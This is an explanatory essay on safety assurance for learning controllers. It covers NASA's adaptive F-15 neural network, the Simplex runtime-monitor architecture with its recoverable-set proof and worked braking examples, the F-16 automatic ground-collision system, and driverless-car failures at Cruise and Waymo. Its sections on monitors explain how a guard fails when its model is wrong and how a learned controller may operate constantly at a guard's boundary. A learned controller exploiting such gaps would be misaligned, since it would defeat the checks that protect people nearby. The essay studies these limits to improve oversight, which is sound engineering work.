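On his first flight with the simulated frozen stabilator, Pilot A called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch" and rated it 6 for returning to position and 5 for holding it. A fault in a control channel ended the flight before he could try the network. When he flew the same simulated fault on a later date, again without the network, his ratings improved to 3 for both. The aircraft had not changed, so he had probably learned to fly it.

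This affects whether the project met its target of improving handling by one level after a fault. Compared with the first flight, the network raised pilot A's ratings from Level 2 to Level 1, which Bomben and colleagues call "a marked improvement", but it made no difference compared with the second. The second comparison is fairer because the pilot had some practice with the fault by then.

Stick recordings show that the pilots unknowingly moved the stick diagonally, adding enough roll to cancel the roll caused by the frozen tail. This makes learning harder for the network. Its learning rule links an error to whichever inputs occur with it, so if every pitch command comes with a roll command, the rule cannot easily separate their effects. The pilots' compensation also removes some of the error the network would have learned from. Once the network has reduced the coupling between pitch and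 roll, a diagonal push may itself cause an unwanted roll.

The pilots and the network were both learning within a single task. Pilot A noticed the handling improve after about 30 seconds of formation flying, when the network's recorded weights also changed substantially. During one tracking task, pilot B's rating for pitch went from 4 to 3 and then to 5. The test plan had the pilots fly with the fault first without the network and then with it, so practice may have made the network look more helpful than it was, or it may have left the pilots with habits that no longer suited the aircraft. With two pilots and usually one rating per condition, there is too little data to separate these effects.

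Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who would fly only the larger faults, without first getting used to the small ones. This would give more accurate first impressions, though a guest would still start learning within seconds. They also conclude that preventing oscillation may matter more than removing the coupling for getting a damaged aircraft home, because the pilots coped with the coupling better than expected.

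### Where adaptation helped

The network did better when NASA made the aircraft unstable. This F-15 had canards, small extra wings near the front, whose angle followed the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The engineers multiplied that response by a number that was normally 1. As they lowered the number, eventually below zero, the aircraft became less and less stable in pitch.

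An unstable aircraft needs a minimum control gain to fly straight. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the margin by which the gain could fall before control was lost. His figures, converted from decibels, show that the neural network restored most of the lost margin.

| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, network off | Tolerable fall in gain, network on |
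|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown |

Pilots also gave ratings for the mildest of these settings. In formation flight, pilot A's oscillation rating improved from 4 to 1 with the network on, and pilot B's rating for holding position improved from 4 to 2, although returning to position became slightly harder. During 3 g tracking, pilot B again found roll control worse.

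The network probably helped here because the fault was symmetrical and mainly affected pitch, where more gain was largely the right response. But after the most severe fault flown with the network, the weights kept changing as the pilot repeated a manoeuvre that swept the stick through a range of frequencies. The gain rose further, which reduced the margin against excessive gain and could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The controller did not measure that margin, so, as Bosworth points out, the adaptation would begin to respond only when oscillations appeared. The MH-96 had also relied on oscillation to show that its gain was too high.

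### The redesigned network

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, traced much of the trouble to one of the network's inputs, which included the conventional controller's correction. The controller calculated that correction from the same tracking error as the learning signal, so *e* and *b* usually had the same sign, and their product kept moving the weight in one direction. A delay of about 50 to 60 milliseconds between the computers made this worse, because it produced errors that no weight could remove. As the weight grew, the gain rose and the aircraft oscillated, which gave the network more error to learn from. The original team had used large dead zones and weight limits to contain this growth, but one of the dead zones also blocked the useful learning in roll.

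The redesigned network took its inputs from the reference model's commands instead. It had one dead zone per axis rather than one per input, and it learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres. Weights that were not reducing any error decayed towards zero. The yaw network also learned from sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft moves sideways through the air.

With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the pilots' average rating for holding formation was 4 without a network, 5 with the original network and 3 with the redesigned one. When they banked from side to side, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the original, and 7 with the redesign. In discussing the earlier ratings, Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive verdict would require more of them. The flights tested all the changes together, so they don't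 show which ones mattered.

The engineers had flight data from the frozen stabilator when they redesigned the system, then tested it on the same kind of fault. This leaves open how the redesign would handle a fault they had not studied. Bomben and colleagues had already written that the tuning the original design needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

### Verifying software that would change

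Nobody could test in advance the weights the network would have after a fault. A proof guaranteed that the weights and the tracking error would stay within bounds, but an aircraft can still oscillate unpleasantly within those bounds, and the original network had the same kind of proof. Larson and colleagues therefore concentrated on checking whether the software carried out the learning rule correctly and how much harm any of its commands could do.

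For the first, the developers supplied a set of inputs with the expected outputs. The team ran them in the original design software, again after translating the design into C, and again on the research computer connected to a simulator. The team also wrote a test for every formal requirement, and a witness confirmed whether the software passed. The team used procedures to work around the minor defects that remained.

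For the second, they assumed that the network could fail at any moment. They simulated each demanding manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run loaded part of the airframe beyond 80 per cent of its design limit, they did not fly that condition unless further analysis with recorded pilot inputs showed a lower load. This method does not depend on what the network has learned, but it does rely on the monitors and the fallback to conventional control.

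Staff in the control room watched the network's weights live during flights, and the pilot had three ways to switch off the system. According to Bosworth, the only safety disengagements resulted from very aggressive flying, which pushed the network's commands against the floating limiter. The flights therefore showed that the limiter seldom raised false alarms, but the evidence that it could catch a real hardover came from simulation.

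### What a simulated fault leaves out

When the network disengaged in these tests, the aircraft went back to its conventional controls with a working stabilator. After a real jam, the stabilator would still be stuck. The simulated faults had to stay small because a larger one would have made the sudden return to normal too violent. The canard faults were also milder than the simulator had predicted, so the network had less to improve.

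The floating limiter's settings relied on information that would not be available in an emergency. The engineers gave it different settings for each type and size of fault, and changed them again as the fault took effect. They had chosen the fault through a sequence of up to 14 switch and button presses, and the pilots were expecting it.

Real damage can also weaken the structure. NASA used a model of an intact airframe to predict loads, and planned these flights so that the predicted loads stayed within 70 per cent of the design limit. Bomben and colleagues wanted the controller to have an onboard model of how much load the structure could bear, but found the available models too complex and unreliable. The tests also did not include a landing with a fault, because the research controller was cleared only above about 4,600 metres.

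### Later controllers that learn in the air

NASA began a follow-on project in 2009 that aimed for more intuitive adaptive designs and more thorough verification. More recently, German and Dutch researchers tested a controller that started with no model of its aircraft. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 trials on a Cessna Citation II business jet in 2022 and 2023. In most trials, the controller spent roughly the first 20 seconds moving the control surfaces and estimating how the aircraft responded. It then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to follow commands more closely.

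Sixteen of the 21 trials met the researchers' criteria. In two of the other five, the controller's estimate of the aircraft's response had the wrong sign, and in one of those two its commands were also reversed. The last eleven trials, in which the controller kept learning throughout, all succeeded, including some with the landing gear down or the flaps extended. These changes simulated damage, but the pilots made them before the controller engaged, so the trials did not test its response to a sudden fault. The controller also handled only pitch or only roll in each trial. The researchers kept pilots out of the control loop and generated the commands automatically. This avoided the F-15's problem of two learners but did not solve it.

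The AI flights that drew attention in 2026 had a different aim, to have software pilot a fighter. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, reported tests of an AI agent flying an F-16. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes 27 autonomous interceptions by another modified F-16 over eight flights. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* calls the agents flying Sweden's Gripen E "simulation-trained", which means they were trained before take-off.

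Research on controllers that learn during flight continues at the design stage. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* presents a pitch controller for the Cessna Citation X that combines a neural network with a fixed-gain controller. The network adjusts its weights in use, as the F-15's did, while the fixed-gain controller works alongside it to keep the aircraft stable.

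## A verified backup around a learning controller

Nobody could know in advance what the F-15's neural network would learn, so NASA monitored the network and kept a conventional controller ready. The Simplex architecture generalizes this arrangement and backs it with a proof. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, describes the aim as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

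In a Simplex system, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a much simpler, verified controller is the fallback. A monitor checks the machine many times a second and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for this general approach, in which checks during operation replace proof beforehand.

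According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first wanted Simplex so they could try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and replace control software while it was running. Simplex also suits a controller that learns in use, because every update makes it a new, untried controller.

### Checking instead of trusting

Sha illustrates the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short program then checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The list comes out sorted whatever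 the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could take the fast program's place.

Commands to a moving machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. If it might not be, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the monitor allows it, even if it is a poor command.

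Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747. Those laws had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. The secondary controller is "simple" mainly in the sense that engineers know it thoroughly.

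### The recoverable set

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the exact condition. Let *s* be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be its state one time step after command *a*. The backup controller's command in state *s* is β(*s*), and *U* is the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The recoverable set *R* is then the largest set of states for which

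- if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*, and
- no state in *R* is in *U*.

In other words, from any state in *R*, the backup can keep the machine out of danger indefinitely.

The machine starts in *R*. At each step, the monitor computes the state that the capable controller's command would lead to. If that state is in *R*, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup acts instead, and by the definition of *R* the next state is still in *R*. The machine therefore never leaves *R* and never reaches an unsafe state.

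This argument holds however the capable controller chose its command, whether the controller is a well-trained network, a badly trained one or one that rewrote itself a second ago. The original proof therefore still applies after the controller modifies itself, whereas most designs need new evidence after each modification.

The proof still depends on the rest of the system. The monitor must have accurate data on the machine's state, and *f* must describe the real machine. Sha adds that the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the backup, and that both must run on time. The monitor must also account for future states. The F-15's first monitor reacted only to the aircraft's present state, which left too little room for recovery.

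### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The backup controller simply brakes, at 5 m/s². The monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the learning controller could at worst accelerate at 2 m/s². If the monitor lets the car continue, then by the next check the car may have covered

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

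and be moving at 20.2 m/s. Stopping from speed *v* with braking *b* takes *v*²/(2*b*), which gives

20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 m.

The monitor must therefore switch to the brakes if the obstacle is closer than about 42.8 metres. The car could stop in 40 metres if it braked at once, and the interval between checks adds the other 2.8 metres. With one check a second, the threshold would be 69.4 metres.

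This version of the monitor assumes the worst possible command, whatever the learning controller actually sends. Phan and colleagues also describe a monitor that simulates the actual command for one step. If the controller is already braking fully, this second monitor can let the car come within 40 metres, because the car will still be recoverable at the next check. The second monitor interferes less but needs a more detailed model of the car.

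Suppose rain reduces the available braking to 3 m/s². Stopping from 20.2 m/s then takes 68 metres, so the monitor should switch at about 70 metres. If it still switches at 42.8 metres, a car just outside that distance continues to the next check and starts braking with 40.8 metres left. It hits the obstacle at 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h. The monitor and the backup both behave as verified, but the braking figure used in the proof is too high for the wet road.

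### The dilemma of the fixed or adapting monitor

If the engineers fixed the monitor at the wet-road distance, it would intervene 27 metres too early on dry roads. Setting it for ice would be worse. With braking of 1 m/s², the distance is about 206 metres, and a car that kept that gap from everything ahead would be useless in a city. A fixed monitor will intervene either too early most of the time or too late some of the time, and the problem gets worse if the brakes wear or the car moves to a different climate.

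The alternative is a monitor that estimates the road's grip and adjusts its switching distance, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate. If the monitor estimates maximum braking at 4 m/s² when the true value is 3, it will switch at 53 metres, which is 17 metres too late. The estimate is also likely to rest on little good evidence, because the best evidence comes from hard braking, which is seldom needed. Simplex removed the need to verify the learning controller, but an adapting monitor would itself have to be verified as it changes, and the rest of the system relies on it.

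Shortening the monitor's distance is riskier than lengthening it. If the monitor can only lengthen the distance, a bad estimate makes the car slow and irritating but no more likely to hit what is ahead, provided that unnecessary braking is harmless. Shortening the distance removes protection, so it needs evidence as strong as the evidence for the original setting. A designer could start from the wet-road distance and let the monitor shorten it only when a separately verified sensor shows a dry road. This reduces the problem to verifying one sensor.

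### Retraining while the backup drives

Phan and colleagues write that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it has taken over. That makes the design fail-degraded, or fail-safe if the backup only brings the machine to rest. Their Neural Simplex Architecture adds correction. After a switch to the backup, the architecture retrains the neural controller and may then return control to it.

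While the backup controls the machine, the network keeps producing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. The software simulates one step of each command. It gives a large penalty to any command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set and scores the others on performance. The network's parameters change after every step. Control returns to the network when a short simulation predicts no new switch to the backup, or when the machine is well clear of the set's boundary. The monitor still checks every command, so returning control too early wastes time but does not break the guarantee.

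The main experiment used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s and it could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it could always stop within 0.2 metres. A rover at top speed was recoverable if every obstacle was at least 0.41 metres away, a distance that included a safety margin and a small allowance for blind spots between its 32 distance sensors. The network regained control from the backup only at 0.81 metres, which prevented rapid switching between the two.

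The monitor switched to the backup in 456 of 10,000 runs. The backup drove for a total of 70,974 time steps, and the network received one update at each step. Phan and colleagues then tested saved versions of the network without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points. They ended a run when the monitor would have intervened.

| Retraining updates | Monitor would have intervened | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
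|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The final network was clearly better, and these 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. Retraining concentrated on the situations that had caused trouble. The improvement was not steady, however. After 20,000 updates there were 21 fewer interventions, but 14 more runs timed out and the average score was slightly worse than at the start. Even the final network would have needed the backup in eight of 1,000 runs.

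A second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The backup could only turn off the pump, because insulin can't be removed once given. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. During retraining, the monitor switched to the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

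Their most useful result for other designers may be a smaller one, from a simulation in which the controller had to keep a pole upright. They trained some networks behind a filter that replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and used the replacement as the training example. They trained others by penalising the unrecoverable command itself. In tests from 1,000 starting points, every run of the networks trained with the filter ended in an unrecoverable command, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. The networks trained with the penalty produced no unrecoverable commands. A backup that replaces a learner's bad commands without marking them as bad can therefore prevent it from learning to avoid them.

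These simulations could not reveal the wet-road problem, because the monitor predicted the rover's motion with the same equations the simulator used to move it. On a real machine with a wrong model, the retrained network would share the monitor's fault, since a network that practises in a simulation of a dry road learns to brake for a dry road. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real machine to future work.

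More recent work has kept the basic design. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) combines a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional fallback. Control returns to the learned controller when the system is safe and stable. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes two implementations that have learning-based components and are meant to guide engineers.

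### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which guards a human pilot. Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify, and fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of which way is down. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

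Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. The manufacturer's count depends on judging that each pilot would not have recovered alone, but some cases leave little doubt. Jaros (2016), in *In the Seat With AGCAS*, recounts how a student passed out at 17,000 feet and dived at supersonic speed while his instructor called three times for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up from 8,760 feet.

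Earlier systems only gave warnings. An Air Force programme manager told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had six such systems and that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots who got too many early ones ignored them or switched the systems off. The developers therefore had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Pilots did not like to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The automatic system activates only when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, by which point an alert pilot would normally have acted.

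False alarms still occur. A pilot from a test squadron told Jaros of three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 flight hours, though this is one squadron's recollection and not a fleet statistic. According to Lockheed Martin's page, more than 600 F-16s have the system. Assuming each flew 200 hours a year, the squadron's rate would produce about 360 nuisance pull-ups a year, compared with roughly one save. That ratio can be acceptable because a missed pull-up kills the pilot, while an unwanted one usually just interrupts a training flight for a few seconds.

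Simplex puts its guarantee first, but the F-16 system ranks avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). When it is uncertain, it does nothing. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents open-source versions for other aircraft, gives the example of a system that disables itself if it cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is. The F-16's designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. A Simplex proof would cover every case that satisfies its assumptions, but the system would have had to intervene earlier to provide one, and pilots might have switched it off.

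The pilot can also override the system, which weakens Sha's condition that the unverified part must not interfere with the backup. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR quotes Mark Skoog, one of the developers, on tests in which pilots had full authority to override. The aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude when a pilot pushed in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds.

The F-16 system does not learn, so its record is evidence for the monitor and the backup but not for the retraining. The record may also overstate how well the monitor and backup would work with a learned controller. Human pilots fear the ground, which creates a gap between normal flying and the point where the system acts and so keeps nuisance activations low. A learned controller has no such fear unless its training supplies an equivalent, and it may constantly fly at the boundary. This matters now that the US Air Force is testing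 F-16s that AI agents can fly (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

Humans may lose some of that caution too. Lyons and colleagues, who interviewed 15 test pilots, warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much might fly more aggressively. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that the cockpit display showing an approaching activation could change how pilots fly. Pilots may then fly in ways that engineers did not test the guard against.

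Other aircraft need more complicated backups. A light aeroplane cannot climb as steeply as a fighter, so the FAA VAIL Project lets its controllers choose from at least three escapes: straight up, left or right. A pull-up can also put an aircraft in another's path. Air Force Magazine describes a companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions that has nine manoeuvres and coordinates them with the other aircraft by data link. Combining the two systems required ranking commands that might conflict. Each addition makes the backup controller more complex and harder to verify.

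### Guards that have to recognise danger

The F-16 system can avoid the ground without sensing it, because it has a map and gets the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation. This works for mountains because they don't move, but a map can't show where a pedestrian will be.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this the central difficulty for guards, their term for monitors of this kind. A guard checks commands against a model of its surroundings. If that model is machine-learned, the guard depends on the kind of component it was supposed to make safe. In the braking example, the 42.8 metres would not help if the camera software had mistaken the obstacle for a shadow. Some methods guarantee that a small change in the image will not abruptly change a network's output, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that these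 work only for fairly simple systems, and a stable output can still be wrong.

The objection is sound but does not apply everywhere. Bloomfield and Rushby's own counterexample is a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect when it is about to leave, and conventional guidance can turn it back, however strange the AI flying it. Sometimes engineers can change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. They can also choose quantities that ordinary instruments measure. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby cite nuclear plants, whose protection systems enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow instead of sensing the core in detail.

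For a car in traffic, the nearest equivalent is an emergency brake with its own simple sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is enough. One study of American road accidents sorted them into 37 categories, and forward collisions account for only some of these. Braking is also not always the right response, and the main controller would have to avoid safe manoeuvres that were likely to trigger the brake. They acknowledge a more hopeful view, that the many routes to an accident may not matter for a last-second guard because it can do little except brake or swerve.

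A guard with learned perception could detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly, but it raises the wet-road dilemma again. A fixed perception model will become less accurate as vehicles and streets change, while a model that retrains itself needs its own assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers, in which a simpler guard monitors the learned one and engineers can verify the last layer by conventional means. On a public road, that last layer might be little more than the emergency brake, so the strongest guarantee would cover only the dangers that braking can prevent.

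## Driverless cars that stop when something goes wrong

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over when its software can't handle a situation. It usually stops instead, which makes it fail-safe wherever stopping is safe. Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise have both run such taxis on American streets. Between trips, engineers correct the software and send the new version to every car.

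### Stopping, pulling over and asking for help

When something goes wrong in traffic, the car can stop in its lane. This is quick and requires little information about the surroundings, but it blocks the road, and a following driver may run into the car. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep moving while something is wrong, and its software must detect what is around and underneath the car. The car can also contact a remote worker for information or advice. This adds human judgement, but it depends on a working connection and a free worker, and the car may block traffic while it waits.

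The stop that ends a failed trip is the "minimal risk condition" from the first section. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines its terms for automated driving in J3016. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Waymo classes its system as Level 4, meaning it should manage failures and stop safely without human help. But Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that J3016 requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that it explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

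In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, Cruise described how its cars chose between stopping and pulling over after a collision. One part of the software estimated who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases it then pulled the car out of traffic, and in others it kept the car stationary. Making the right choice therefore depended on the accuracy of those estimates.

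### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing against the pedestrian signal and walked through the Cruise car's lane. While she was there, the Cruise car more than doubled its speed to about 22 km/h, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

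Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the next few seconds from reports Cruise commissioned. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and steering. |
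| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging her underneath. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connect to the car. |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

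The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries. If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have touched her.

The software had classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled the car over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent traced this decision to three errors: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. Just before the impact, the car's bodywork hid much of her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them.

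Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman calls the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the parts worked as designed but the design was inadequate for the situation. Testing each component against its specification would not have revealed it.

The car's reaction to wheel slip probably prevented worse injuries, since the pull-over might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. Wheel slip is easy to measure, and software can detect it without recognising a person. Like the pressure and temperature limits in a nuclear plant, it was a crude sign of trouble that didn't depend on the car's mistaken picture of the scene.

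### Whether to move after a collision

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because earlier ones had stopped in traffic and drawn heavy criticism. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second. Remote workers connected within five seconds and could see and hear that the car had hit a pedestrian, but by then it was already pulling over.

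A car that has just hit something it can't identify should wait, even if it blocks a lane for a few seconds while the workers' delayed video arrives. Exponent itself acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software. It told NHTSA that, with the new version, the car would have stayed still after this collision. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen again every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is extremely rare for one car but not for a large fleet. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, an event this rare would happen once every five to fifty weeks.

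After the crash, Cruise kept running driverless cars in California until the state suspended its permits on 24 October. It paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later. Koopman argues that the shutdown had more to do with Cruise's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging than with the crash itself. Cruise said an outside review had not established any intent to mislead regulators.

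### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This usually worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that day. This figure must count individual crossings rather than separate signals, since only hundreds of signals were out.

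Some of the cars, however, sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests came in faster than the workers could answer. Waymo attributes the delays to this backlog, and they added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), which may have made remote help harder to reach.

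A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, who take 30 seconds to answer each request and so can handle 2,400 an hour. Normally each car sends one request per hour of driving, and about eight cars are stopped waiting for an answer at any moment. In a power cut, each car sends four requests per hour of driving. The workers fall behind until only 600 cars are still driving, because 600 cars send the 2,400 requests an hour that the workers can handle. The other 400, nearly fifty times the normal number, are stopped in the road for about ten minutes at a time.

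Doubling the number of workers would leave just over 30 cars waiting, while halving the requests per car would leave fewer than 20. Waymo took the second approach and began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it would revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Removing requests also removes human checks, so the change is safe only if the software handles dark junctions well by itself.

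Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car but may not be able to get round several. So the chance that a stop does harm, which the comparison in the first section held constant, rises with the number of cars already stopped. Robotaxis also blocked one another. According to an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

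Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Clearing the streets required a decision about the whole fleet, which no single car could have made.

### Getting out of the way of ambulances

Waymo says it parked its cars partly to keep them from obstructing emergency vehicles, but it doesn't say whether they had already delayed any. Axios warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could get in the way of the emergency response to an earthquake, flood or fire.

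A smaller jam followed on 4 July 2026, when crowds leaving a fireworks show filled the streets of northern San Francisco. Silicon Canals reports that several Waymo cars stuck in the traffic ran out of battery while idling and needed towing. A stopped car with its computers on still uses energy, so a stop that is harmless at first may later leave a dead vehicle in the road.

Four days later, the US regulator wrote to developers asking them to deal with the problem (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into active emergency scenes. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) adds that cars had failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator called this a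 functional insufficiency, the term Koopman had used for the Cruise crash. It planned to meet developers by the end of the month.

If the cars stopped more readily, they might stay out of emergency scenes, but more of them would end up in an ambulance's path. To avoid both problems, a car has to recognise what is happening around it, which the Cruise car failed to do in its crash, and sometimes move out of the way.

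The letter was a request, and NHTSA was still working on safety standards for driverless cars. A January 2026 draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would define "minimal risk condition" in federal law. The draft takes its definitions of Level 4 and Level 5 automation directly from J3016.

### An update that taught cars to pass school buses

Stopping doesn't change the car's software, so the car is likely to have the same trouble in the same situation until engineers update the fleet. People can test each version before it is released, but any mistake they miss reaches every car.

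American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software version dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The August version changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus, and the older feature then made the car move. The feature had not caused this problem before the update, so testing either part alone might have missed the fault.

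The Cruise car had made a similar mistake. It too had stopped, and its software too gave clearing the road priority over staying still.

Waymo dated the first known incident to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first incident. The new version no longer put clearing the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, but no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after every car had received the correction. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and it declined the Austin, Texas, school district's request to suspend service.

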